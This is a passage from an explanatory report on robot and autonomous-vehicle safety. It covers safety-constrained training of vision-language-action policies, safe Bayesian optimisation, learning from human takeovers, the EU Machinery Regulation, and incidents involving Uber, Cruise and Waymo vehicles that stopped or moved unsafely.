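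Training for safety probably reduced task success so little here because many accidents also got in the way of the task. A robot that keeps driving into a corner commits violations and never finds the object. When robots were trained only for success, runs with more violations were significantly more likely to fail. The result might differ for a task where the dangerous method is also the fastest, as in the tray example.

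The researchers set each budget at 20% of the cost that success-only training had settled at. For finding objects, that cost was 11.6, so the budget was about 2.3, and the trained policy averaged 1.9. The policy used most of its budget, as one would expect, because the formula doesn't reward a robot for lowering the cost further. A 10% budget lowered the cost further but slightly reduced success.

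SafeVLA training also changed how the robot failed. In scenes where success was almost impossible, the policy trained only for success had an average safety-violation score of 71.7, mainly because it kept colliding with things. The SafeVLA policy averaged 2.2, and it tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop.

The method needed the dangerous practice scenes. When Zhang and colleagues used it in simple one-room homes without the added hazards, the safety cost score for finding objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Safety during training conflicts with safety afterwards, because a robot needs to meet hazards in practice to learn to avoid them. A simulator removes most of this conflict because nothing real gets broken. The team also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but this was a demonstration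 rather than a measured trial.

Newer methods change how the robot learns about safety penalties. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA on the future penalties that a video world model predicts, so the VLA can learn from predicted accidents without having real ones. *ShieldVLA* learns a reachability value from camera images. Its policy pursues reward where that value indicates safety and practises recovery near danger, instead of continually balancing reward against penalties. Across five benchmarks, its average safety penalty was 57% lower than SafeVLA's and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

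### Tasks completed unsafely

A robot can put a bottle on a shelf as requested but slam it down or knock over a salt shaker on the way. Most benchmarks count this as a success. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured how often it happens. (Despite the name, this benchmark comes from a different team and tests other policies.)

Researchers recorded 24 policies on existing simulated tasks and scored each run against up to eight rules, leaving out any rule that conflicted with the task. For example, one rule says a robot may not tilt a held object more than 15° while carrying it, but this rule is left out when the task is to put a bottle in a wine rack. Other rules say that objects that are not part of the task may not move more than 5 mm, and that contact forces may not exceed 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg object.

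On tabletop tasks, fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time but broke a rule in 18% to 28% of their runs. Results were worse on kitchen tasks. The table shows the five policies tested on the same kitchen scenes.

| Policy | Completed | Completed safely | Completions that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 23.1% | 46% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 29.0% | 46% |
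| PRTS | 64.1% | 33.7% | 47% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 37.2% | 46% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 44.2% | 46% |

The best policy completed almost twice as many tasks safely as the weakest, but it also completed almost twice as many unsafely. Training for success made these robots more capable, but the share of completed tasks that were done safely stayed about the same.

The exact percentages depend on where the researchers set the limits, and moving a neighbouring cup by 6 mm is too minor to call an accident. The ranking of policies stayed broadly the same when they made the limits moderately stricter or looser. The rules may be wrong for some tasks. Every policy broke at least one rule each time it successfully moved an object from a drawer to the counter, so enforcing the rules strictly could leave the robot unable to do that task. Fan and colleagues also caution that the simulator measures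 brief impacts imprecisely. In a small test on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

The same scores can improve a policy. The researchers recorded 1,600 runs of the VLA π0.5 and selected 607 pairs that began from the same position, where both runs succeeded but only one was safe. They trained the policy to prefer the safe run. Averaged over three rounds of training, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Rewarding success could not have produced this improvement, because both runs in each pair would have earned the same reward.

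### Trying only settings that are probably safe

A robot cannot learn from accidents when every trial uses the real machine and a single failure could wreck it. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, starts from settings that engineers know to be safe and tries new ones in small steps outwards.

It relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how well the robot will perform with settings it has not tried. For each setting a, the model gives a mean prediction μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a). The standard deviation is small near settings the robot has already tried and grows with distance. SafeOpt computes a lower confidence bound,

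l(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a),

and tries a setting only if l(a) is at least J_min, the lowest performance that counts as safe. The number β determines how cautious the search is.

Suppose J_min is 4 and β is 2. For some untried setting, the model predicts a performance of 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The lower bound is 3, so the robot is not allowed to try that setting. After a good trial at a neighbouring setting, the prediction is still 6 but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.8. The bound is now 4.4, so the setting becomes available. From the available settings, SafeOpt selects those that might be the best and those that might make further settings available, then tries the one with the most uncertain prediction.

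*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small drone with four rotors. The algorithm tuned two numbers that control how strongly the drone reacts to its position and speed. It chose from 10,000 combinations, some of which would have crashed the drone. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways and settle.

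The drone began with settings that were stable but sluggish. In 30 trials, it never fell below the safety threshold, and it ended with a fast, smooth response. An ordinary search would have begun with the most uncertain combination of settings, which makes the drone unstable. This was only one series of trials. With β at 2, a setting that only just qualifies as safe still has about a 2% chance of being unsafe, even if the model is right.

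### Stuck near the starting point

SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the settings it can reach safely. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) defines these exactly. Let g(a) be the safety margin of setting a, L the fastest rate at which the margin can change and ε the accuracy of the measurements. A new setting a is reachable if some reachable setting a′ satisfies

g(a′) − ε − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0,

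where ‖a − a′‖ is the distance between them. If a known setting has a margin of 2, ε is 0.2 and L is 4, every setting within 0.45 of it is safe. The robot can then move outwards from those settings in the same way. With high probability, every trial is safe and the search eventually comes within ε of the best performance in the reachable region.

A better setting may lie outside that region. *BOATS* (2024) gives an example with a single parameter that is safe from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The best value is 14, but a search that starts in the lower range never reaches it because it would have to pass through unsafe values. Similarly, a walking robot might be stable at a slow shuffle and at a brisk walk but fall with any gait in between. If SafeOpt started from the shuffle, it would improve the shuffle but never reach the brisk walk.

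*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for crossing such gaps. The method first learns which states a known backup policy can rescue the robot from. It then tries settings that might be unsafe, monitors the robot throughout, and switches to the backup if the robot reaches the edge of the recoverable states. The backup does the same job as the fallback in a safety filter. The researchers tested the method on a pendulum balanced by a motorised arm.

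The guarantee also depends on an upper bound on how irregular the performance function is, and engineers rarely know this bound. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that if they set it too low, the algorithm breaks the safety limit far more often than it should. Setting it too high can leave the search stuck at the start. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms relying on this bound cannot currently ensure safety in practice. A newer version, described in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), estimates the bound from data and has safely tuned the controller of a real pendulum.

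SafeOpt works best with few parameters, because the number of combinations multiplies with each added parameter, just as a reachability grid grows with each added variable. Engineers could use it to tune a robot's speed limit or grip force, but not to train a VLA, which has billions of parameters.

### Learning from takeovers

Demonstrations are a safe way to begin training because a person controls the robot throughout. But people who demonstrate a task well rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so when the robot later acts alone, one error can take it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

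Suppose the robot has a probability ε of making an error at each step in familiar situations. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong after its first error, and the expected number of wrong steps over a T-step task is about εT²/2. If it can always recover immediately, the expected number is εT. For a 200-step task with ε = 0.001, that means about 20 wrong steps in the worst case and 0.2 with immediate recovery.

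DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method from 2011, teaches the robot to recover from its mistakes. Engineers train a policy on demonstrations, let the robot act, and record the situations it gets into. A person then marks what they would have done in each one. The engineers add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat.

In the original method, the robot may carry out its own mistakes while gathering this data, which is unacceptable if it is holding a pan of hot oil. In later variants such as HG-DAgger, a supervisor takes the controls when something starts to go wrong, and the robot learns from the correction. Some of the robots that ask for help also learn this way. The takeover prevents an accident and provides an example of recovery. Engineers have to treat the moments just before the takeover separately, because a policy that imitated them would learn to repeat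 the error.

Supervising a robot can take a lot of time even when interventions are rare. If a supervisor steers for 5% of a ten-hour session, the corrections take half an hour, but the supervisor has to watch for all ten hours. A robot with a calibrated threshold for asking for help would let the supervisor do something else in between, or look after several robots. If each robot needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 1.4% of the time with four robots and 8.6% with ten. A fair test of takeover learning would therefore count the supervisor's total hours, and compare the gain in success with the gain from spending the same hours on extra demonstrations.

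Takeovers correct common mistakes quickly but rare ones slowly. If a robot goes wrong ten times an hour, a supervisor can collect 100 corrections in a working day or two. When it goes wrong only once every hundred hours, collecting another 100 takes about 10,000 hours of watching. Supervisors are also likely to pay less attention by then, so they may miss the rare mistakes that do occur.

### Freezing the policy before release

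A robot could keep learning after it reaches its owner, but each update might damage something that worked. For example, a robot that learns to carry heavy pans may begin to grip wineglasses harder. Engineers can prevent this by training the robot offline. They collect records from robots at work, train a new policy on separate computers, test it, and release it as a fixed version. Gao and colleagues treat these as distinct steps. In their account, new weights (the numbers that training adjusts) need validation before release, and releasing them does not by itself put them into use on any robot.

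The main test is for regressions, meaning things the old policy did properly and the new one does not. Detecting rare failures takes many runs. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure, so engineers need roughly 300 clean runs to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. For a robot with 50 skills, that means 15,000 runs, which at two minutes each would take 500 hours on one real robot, so most of this testing has to happen in simulation.

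Engineers also have to test the exact version they intend to release. Fan and colleagues trained three policies with the same method, changing only the random seed. The best policy was safe in 94.5% of runs, but the average for all three was 90.8%, so the other two must have averaged about 89%.

Freezing the policy means the robot runs the same policy that was tested, which also makes accidents easier to investigate. But a frozen policy cannot adapt when its surroundings change. Zhang and colleagues tested the finished SafeVLA policy in homes with altered colours, lighting or materials. The table shows its results on object-finding tasks.

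| Surroundings | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| New lighting | 83.3% | 2.5 |
| New materials | 83.9% | 3.0 |
| New colours | 80.4% | 3.1 |
| All three | 81.7% | 3.2 |

The policy remained far safer than one trained only for success, but its safety cost exceeded the training budget of about 2.3 in every altered setting. When it had to pick things up among new colours, success fell only from 92.8% to 90.2%, while safety cost rose from 0.4 to 1.8. An owner who noticed only whether the robot finished its jobs would probably miss the change. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) is a benchmark that varies the scene, the camera images and the wording of commands separately. Changes to the scene or images reduced safety far more than changes to the wording did.

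One compromise is to let the robot keep learning within limits. *SafeAdapt* (2026) identifies a region of possible weights in which every policy behaves safely on a task the robot has already learned, and restricts later updates to that region. This resembles Gordon's small edits that can never break a rule, and has a similar drawback: the weights a new task needs may lie outside the region. The definition of safety is also narrow. An action counts as safe if the next state is safe, so if a robot were driving too fast to stop, its actions would count as safe until just before it crashed, unless designers had also marked such states as unsafe.

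Another compromise is to freeze the weights but let the robot add to its memory, which Gao and colleagues distinguish from training. A robot could record, without any change to its policy, that the blue cups in this house are china. But its behaviour would still change, and tests before release cannot cover everything it might later remember.

### European rules for machines that keep learning

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets limits on machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. The regulation entered into force in July 2023, and most of it applies from 20 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU Machinery Regulation outlining quality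 of service requirements*.

*The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the farm machinery trade association CEMA, explains that manufacturers' risk assessments must also consider how a self-evolving machine will behave after it goes on sale, particularly where it will move and what tasks it will perform. Manufacturers must also store data on the decisions of software that performs a safety function.

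A limit on a robot's movement space is fairly easy to enforce. A farm robot can stay inside a fence, and a safety filter can treat the edge of a permitted area as an obstacle. A limit on tasks is harder to specify for a robot that accepts any spoken request. Defining the task as "housework" excludes very little, but if the maker lists 40 chores, the robot has to decline any other chore, even one it could learn to do safely.

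The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent body must assess, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A VLA that stacks cups would not obviously belong in this category, but a learned safety filter that protects people from the robot might. Makers may therefore prefer a conventional filter that is easier to certify, even if it is more conservative and makes the robot slower.

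It is unclear whether freezing a policy takes a robot outside these rules. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the regulation gives no technical definition of self-evolving behaviour and argues that the term covers much more than many engineers would assume. Later updates may also have legal consequences. The regulation defines "substantial modification", and Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, expects the changes to require people who modify machinery to assess the risks. If a company retrains its robots every month, these assessments could take longer than the training.

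## Stopping safely, and when stopping does harm

A robot still has to do something when a checker rejects its plan, a filter overrides its movement or a person has not yet answered a question. Most designers have it stop, which is also a common fallback in safety filters. But a stationary robot can still hurt people, and a stop that works for one robot may fail when hundreds stop together.

### Safe stops and minimal risk conditions

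A safe stop leaves a robot in a state where it can remain without harming anyone. Engineers can stop a machine in three basic ways: cut its power at once, bring it to rest under control and then cut the power, or bring it to rest and leave the power on so that the motors hold it in place. Cutting the power at once is the most dependable because it doesn't rely on software. The other two are gentler but need a working controller.

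The corresponding term for driverless cars is minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. It comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition. Without one, a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic might qualify.

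Both terms depend on the assumption that a stopped robot is harmless. This is nearly true of a factory arm behind a fence, which can stay where it is all weekend once its brakes lock. It is less true of an arm holding a pan of hot oil over a lit burner. If the arm freezes, the oil keeps heating, and if the gripper opens when the power goes off, the pan falls. To stop safely, the robot would have to put the pan on a cold surface and turn off the burner. It would need to make several more movements correctly, even though its last choice was bad enough to be rejected.

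A walking humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, the fall releases about 530 joules, as much as a 10 kg toolbox dropped from more than 5 m. If a car stops in a junction, other cars may hit it, and it may block an ambulance.

### A one-second delay at Uber

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did.

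| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", discarding her earlier positions at each change |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Detected an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
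| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Handed over control as the operator turned the wheel |

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software did not brake while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

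Once the delay was over, a second rule determined how hard the car braked. The car braked as hard as the software allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed gradually, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the delay began. At the software's braking limit of 7 m/s², it needed nearly 27 m to stop from 43 mph, so it could not have stopped in time. But braking at that rate immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and with that limit the car would still have been travelling at more than 30 mph at impact. The delay was one of several settings that favoured a smooth ride over hard braking.

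The car's maker, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), the NTSB's preliminary report said that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report says more specifically that Volvo's system was switched off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system on, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

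Uber had some reason to fear needless braking. Its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The totals do not show how many followed an unnecessary stop. But safety during the delay depended on the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it.

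After the crash, Uber put a second operator in each car and monitored the operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software to brake as hard as the software's limits allowed, even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and to remember an object's path after reclassifying the object. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, recognising the danger earlier was the better remedy, because it leaves time for a gentle stop and makes the choice between violent braking and no braking much rarer.

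### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped after a crash and then caused further injury by moving. A human driver in the next lane had hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which had nobody in it. Koopman reconstructs the next nine seconds from the investigators' reports.

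The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over to the side of the road to reach a minimal risk condition, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. Her body made a wheel slip, the software registered a fault in the car's motion, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that fault it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

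The software had classified the crash as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. These errors led it to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop.

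Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was already moving again. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their approval before it moved. A delay for checking is much safer before a robot starts moving than before it brakes. Waiting five seconds would have done very little harm because the car was stationary, whereas Uber's one-second wait let a moving car travel about 19 m closer to a pedestrian.

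A car that never moved after a crash would also be dangerous in some places, such as on a railway crossing. Designers could require a person's approval before the car moves, except where staying is plainly dangerous, but those exceptions again depend on the car identifying its location correctly.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise said the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled its 950 cars for a software update meant to keep them still after a similar crash.

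### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars also had a rule for sometimes asking a remote employee to confirm that they may cross and waiting for the answer, and this rule caused trouble during the outage.

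The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, answers slowed down, and some cars sat waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

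By its count, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the cars were stuck in traffic rather than stopped at dark lights, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate.

City officials described worse consequences at a hearing in March 2026, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. They said that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases and that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January Waymo had told the regulator of only a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

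Outside experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo instead blames the backlog of requests. Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

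That is fair in that the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, but the design included the rule that made them wait, and Waymo changed it. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests sets off an internal alert. At the March hearing, a Waymo director said that cars in a regional outage no longer need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

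### When every robot asks at once

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). One agent per about 43 cars can be enough if the cars need help at different times. How often they need help is not public, and all seven companies that answered questions from Senator Markey's office for *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to disclose it.

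An invented example shows what happens when requests arrive together. Suppose 800 cars share 20 agents and each answer takes one minute, so the agents can handle 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks once every two hours, so the fleet sends about 7 requests a minute. All 20 agents are then busy at once for less than one minute in 10,000.

Then the traffic lights go out, and each car requests help once every ten minutes of driving. A car that reaches a junction every minute still crosses nine out of ten without help. But 800 cars now send 80 requests a minute, four times as many as the agents can answer.

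The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If w is the wait in minutes, each car spends 10 minutes driving, w minutes waiting and 1 minute getting its answer. The queue settles when the fleet's requests match what the agents can handle:

800 / (10 + w + 1) = 20.

This gives a wait of 29 minutes. At any moment, 600 of the 800 cars are standing still. Nearly half the fleet stops within the first ten minutes.

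| Change | Wait for each answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 minutes | 600 of 800 |
| Twice as many agents | 9 minutes | 400 of 800 |
| Half the cars withdrawn | 9 minutes | 200 of 400 |
| Cars ask once an hour | Almost none | About 13 of 800 |

Doubling the staff still leaves half the fleet stationary. Cutting the number of requests works far better, which supports Waymo's decision to send its cars information about the outage. Withdrawing cars early helps for the same reason, although they need somewhere to go outside the traffic lanes.

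The rule that a robot should ask when its chance of error exceeds c/L treats c, the penalty for asking a question, as fixed. But when robots queue for answers, each question also delays the robots behind it, so c rises when many robots are unsure at once. A threshold set for quiet periods will therefore make robots ask far too often in a blackout. Designers could raise the threshold as the queue grows, but only for choices where acting without an answer is reasonably safe. Taking turns at a dark junction may be safe enough, but driving past a fallen power line is not.

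Real jams can be worse than this model predicts. Smith notes that some of the Waymo cars were blocking one another, so a car could have permission to go but be unable to move. Agents would then have to answer the front car first, and a system that treats each car separately may not ensure that. Several companies also have their cars pull over if they lose contact with remote staff, so a failed mobile network could stop a whole fleet at once. Koopman worries about this happening in an earthquake, when stalled cars would get in the way of every rescue.

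A remote agent's quick answer can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The companies had all said their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### Stopping too often and too rarely

Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, this time after running out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The mayor raised the matter with the state (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Telling cars about power cuts doesn't keep them from running out of charge, although both problems block traffic in much the same way.

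In the autumn, the cars made the opposite mistake when three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a different highway. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated incursions into construction zones (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no collisions or injuries, and it restricted freeway driving in other markets too. Days later it issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic (Fox Business, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). The remedy is a software update, so the cars stay in service on other roads (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling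 Its Robotaxis*).

The ban applies to the whole fleet and stops every freeway trip, including those that would have met no construction work. Regulators have little choice if they cannot tell in advance which trips will go wrong.

Waymo's own data suggest that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) also cites a CNN investigation that found the cars had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. The findings are consistent because injury statistics don't count near misses or an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late.

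California separately collects the companies' own counts of stops that last at least two minutes and in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. The 1,593 stops during the blackout total at least 53 hours, but this figure doesn't show how long the cars were in anybody's way. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

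Neither set of figures can show whether a particular design choice is good. If a fleet's injury rate falls over a year, the cause may be a new braking rule, better sensors or a move to slower streets. To judge the confirmation rule, Waymo would have to compare similar cars with and without it at similar junctions, and count delays as well as crashes.

Even that comparison would take years for the worst outcomes. Traffic crashes in the United States kill about 1.25 people per 100 million miles driven. Waymo's fleet was driving just over 4 million miles a week in early 2026, so at the national rate there would be about one death every 20 weeks. If a change halved that rate, the improvement would be hard to distinguish from luck for several years. Companies therefore have to judge most design choices by simulation and by more common events, such as hard braking and long stops.

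### Robots that fall when they stop

Unlike a car, a two-legged robot can fall over when it stops, so it has to reach a stable position first. In September 2026, Agility Robotics introduced Digit 5, a humanoid that does this when people come near. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot continuously monitors for people and can move out of the way, stand still or sit down. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. The company's technology chief says the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

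Kneeling lowers the robot's weight and widens its base, so it has much less far to fall if its motors fail or lose power. Standing still is quicker, but the robot is then only as safe as the controller that keeps it balanced. (Gemini Robotics ER 2's halts near people raise the same problem whenever the humanoid stays on its feet.)

Kneeling is safer than stopping upright but takes longer, so the robot has to start sooner. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. At that speed, the person covers 0.8 m if the robot needs half a second to stop and remain standing, and 4.8 m if it needs three seconds to kneel. A robot that always knelt would therefore have to react to anybody within about 5 m, and in a busy warehouse aisle it might spend most of the shift kneeling. Choosing between several responses avoids much of this lost time, provided the robot judges correctly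 which one it needs. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kg), and kneeling is harder with a heavy box.

Agility's announcement and video show that the robot can kneel, but not how often it kneels needlessly, how long it takes to get back to work, or how often it fails to detect a person. A warehouse operator would need those numbers to compare it with an ordinary robot behind a fence.

Safety standards do not yet adequately cover robots that must actively balance. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, received a major revision in 2025, but it was originally developed for arms on fixed bases. Long-standing machinery rules require an emergency stop to end by cutting power to the motors, either immediately or after a controlled stop. A bolted-down arm can do this easily, but a humanoid first has to sit, kneel or lie down, and it may need the emergency stop because it can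 no longer do so. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance.

Makers expect to sell humanoids for work outside fences within about 18 months, but the standards are far from ready, according to *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026). Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, and fewer with standards. Without an agreed test of what counts as a safe stop for a walking robot, each maker has to argue for itself that its robot stops safely, and a cautious buyer may keep the fence, which rules out most of the jobs people want a humanoid for.
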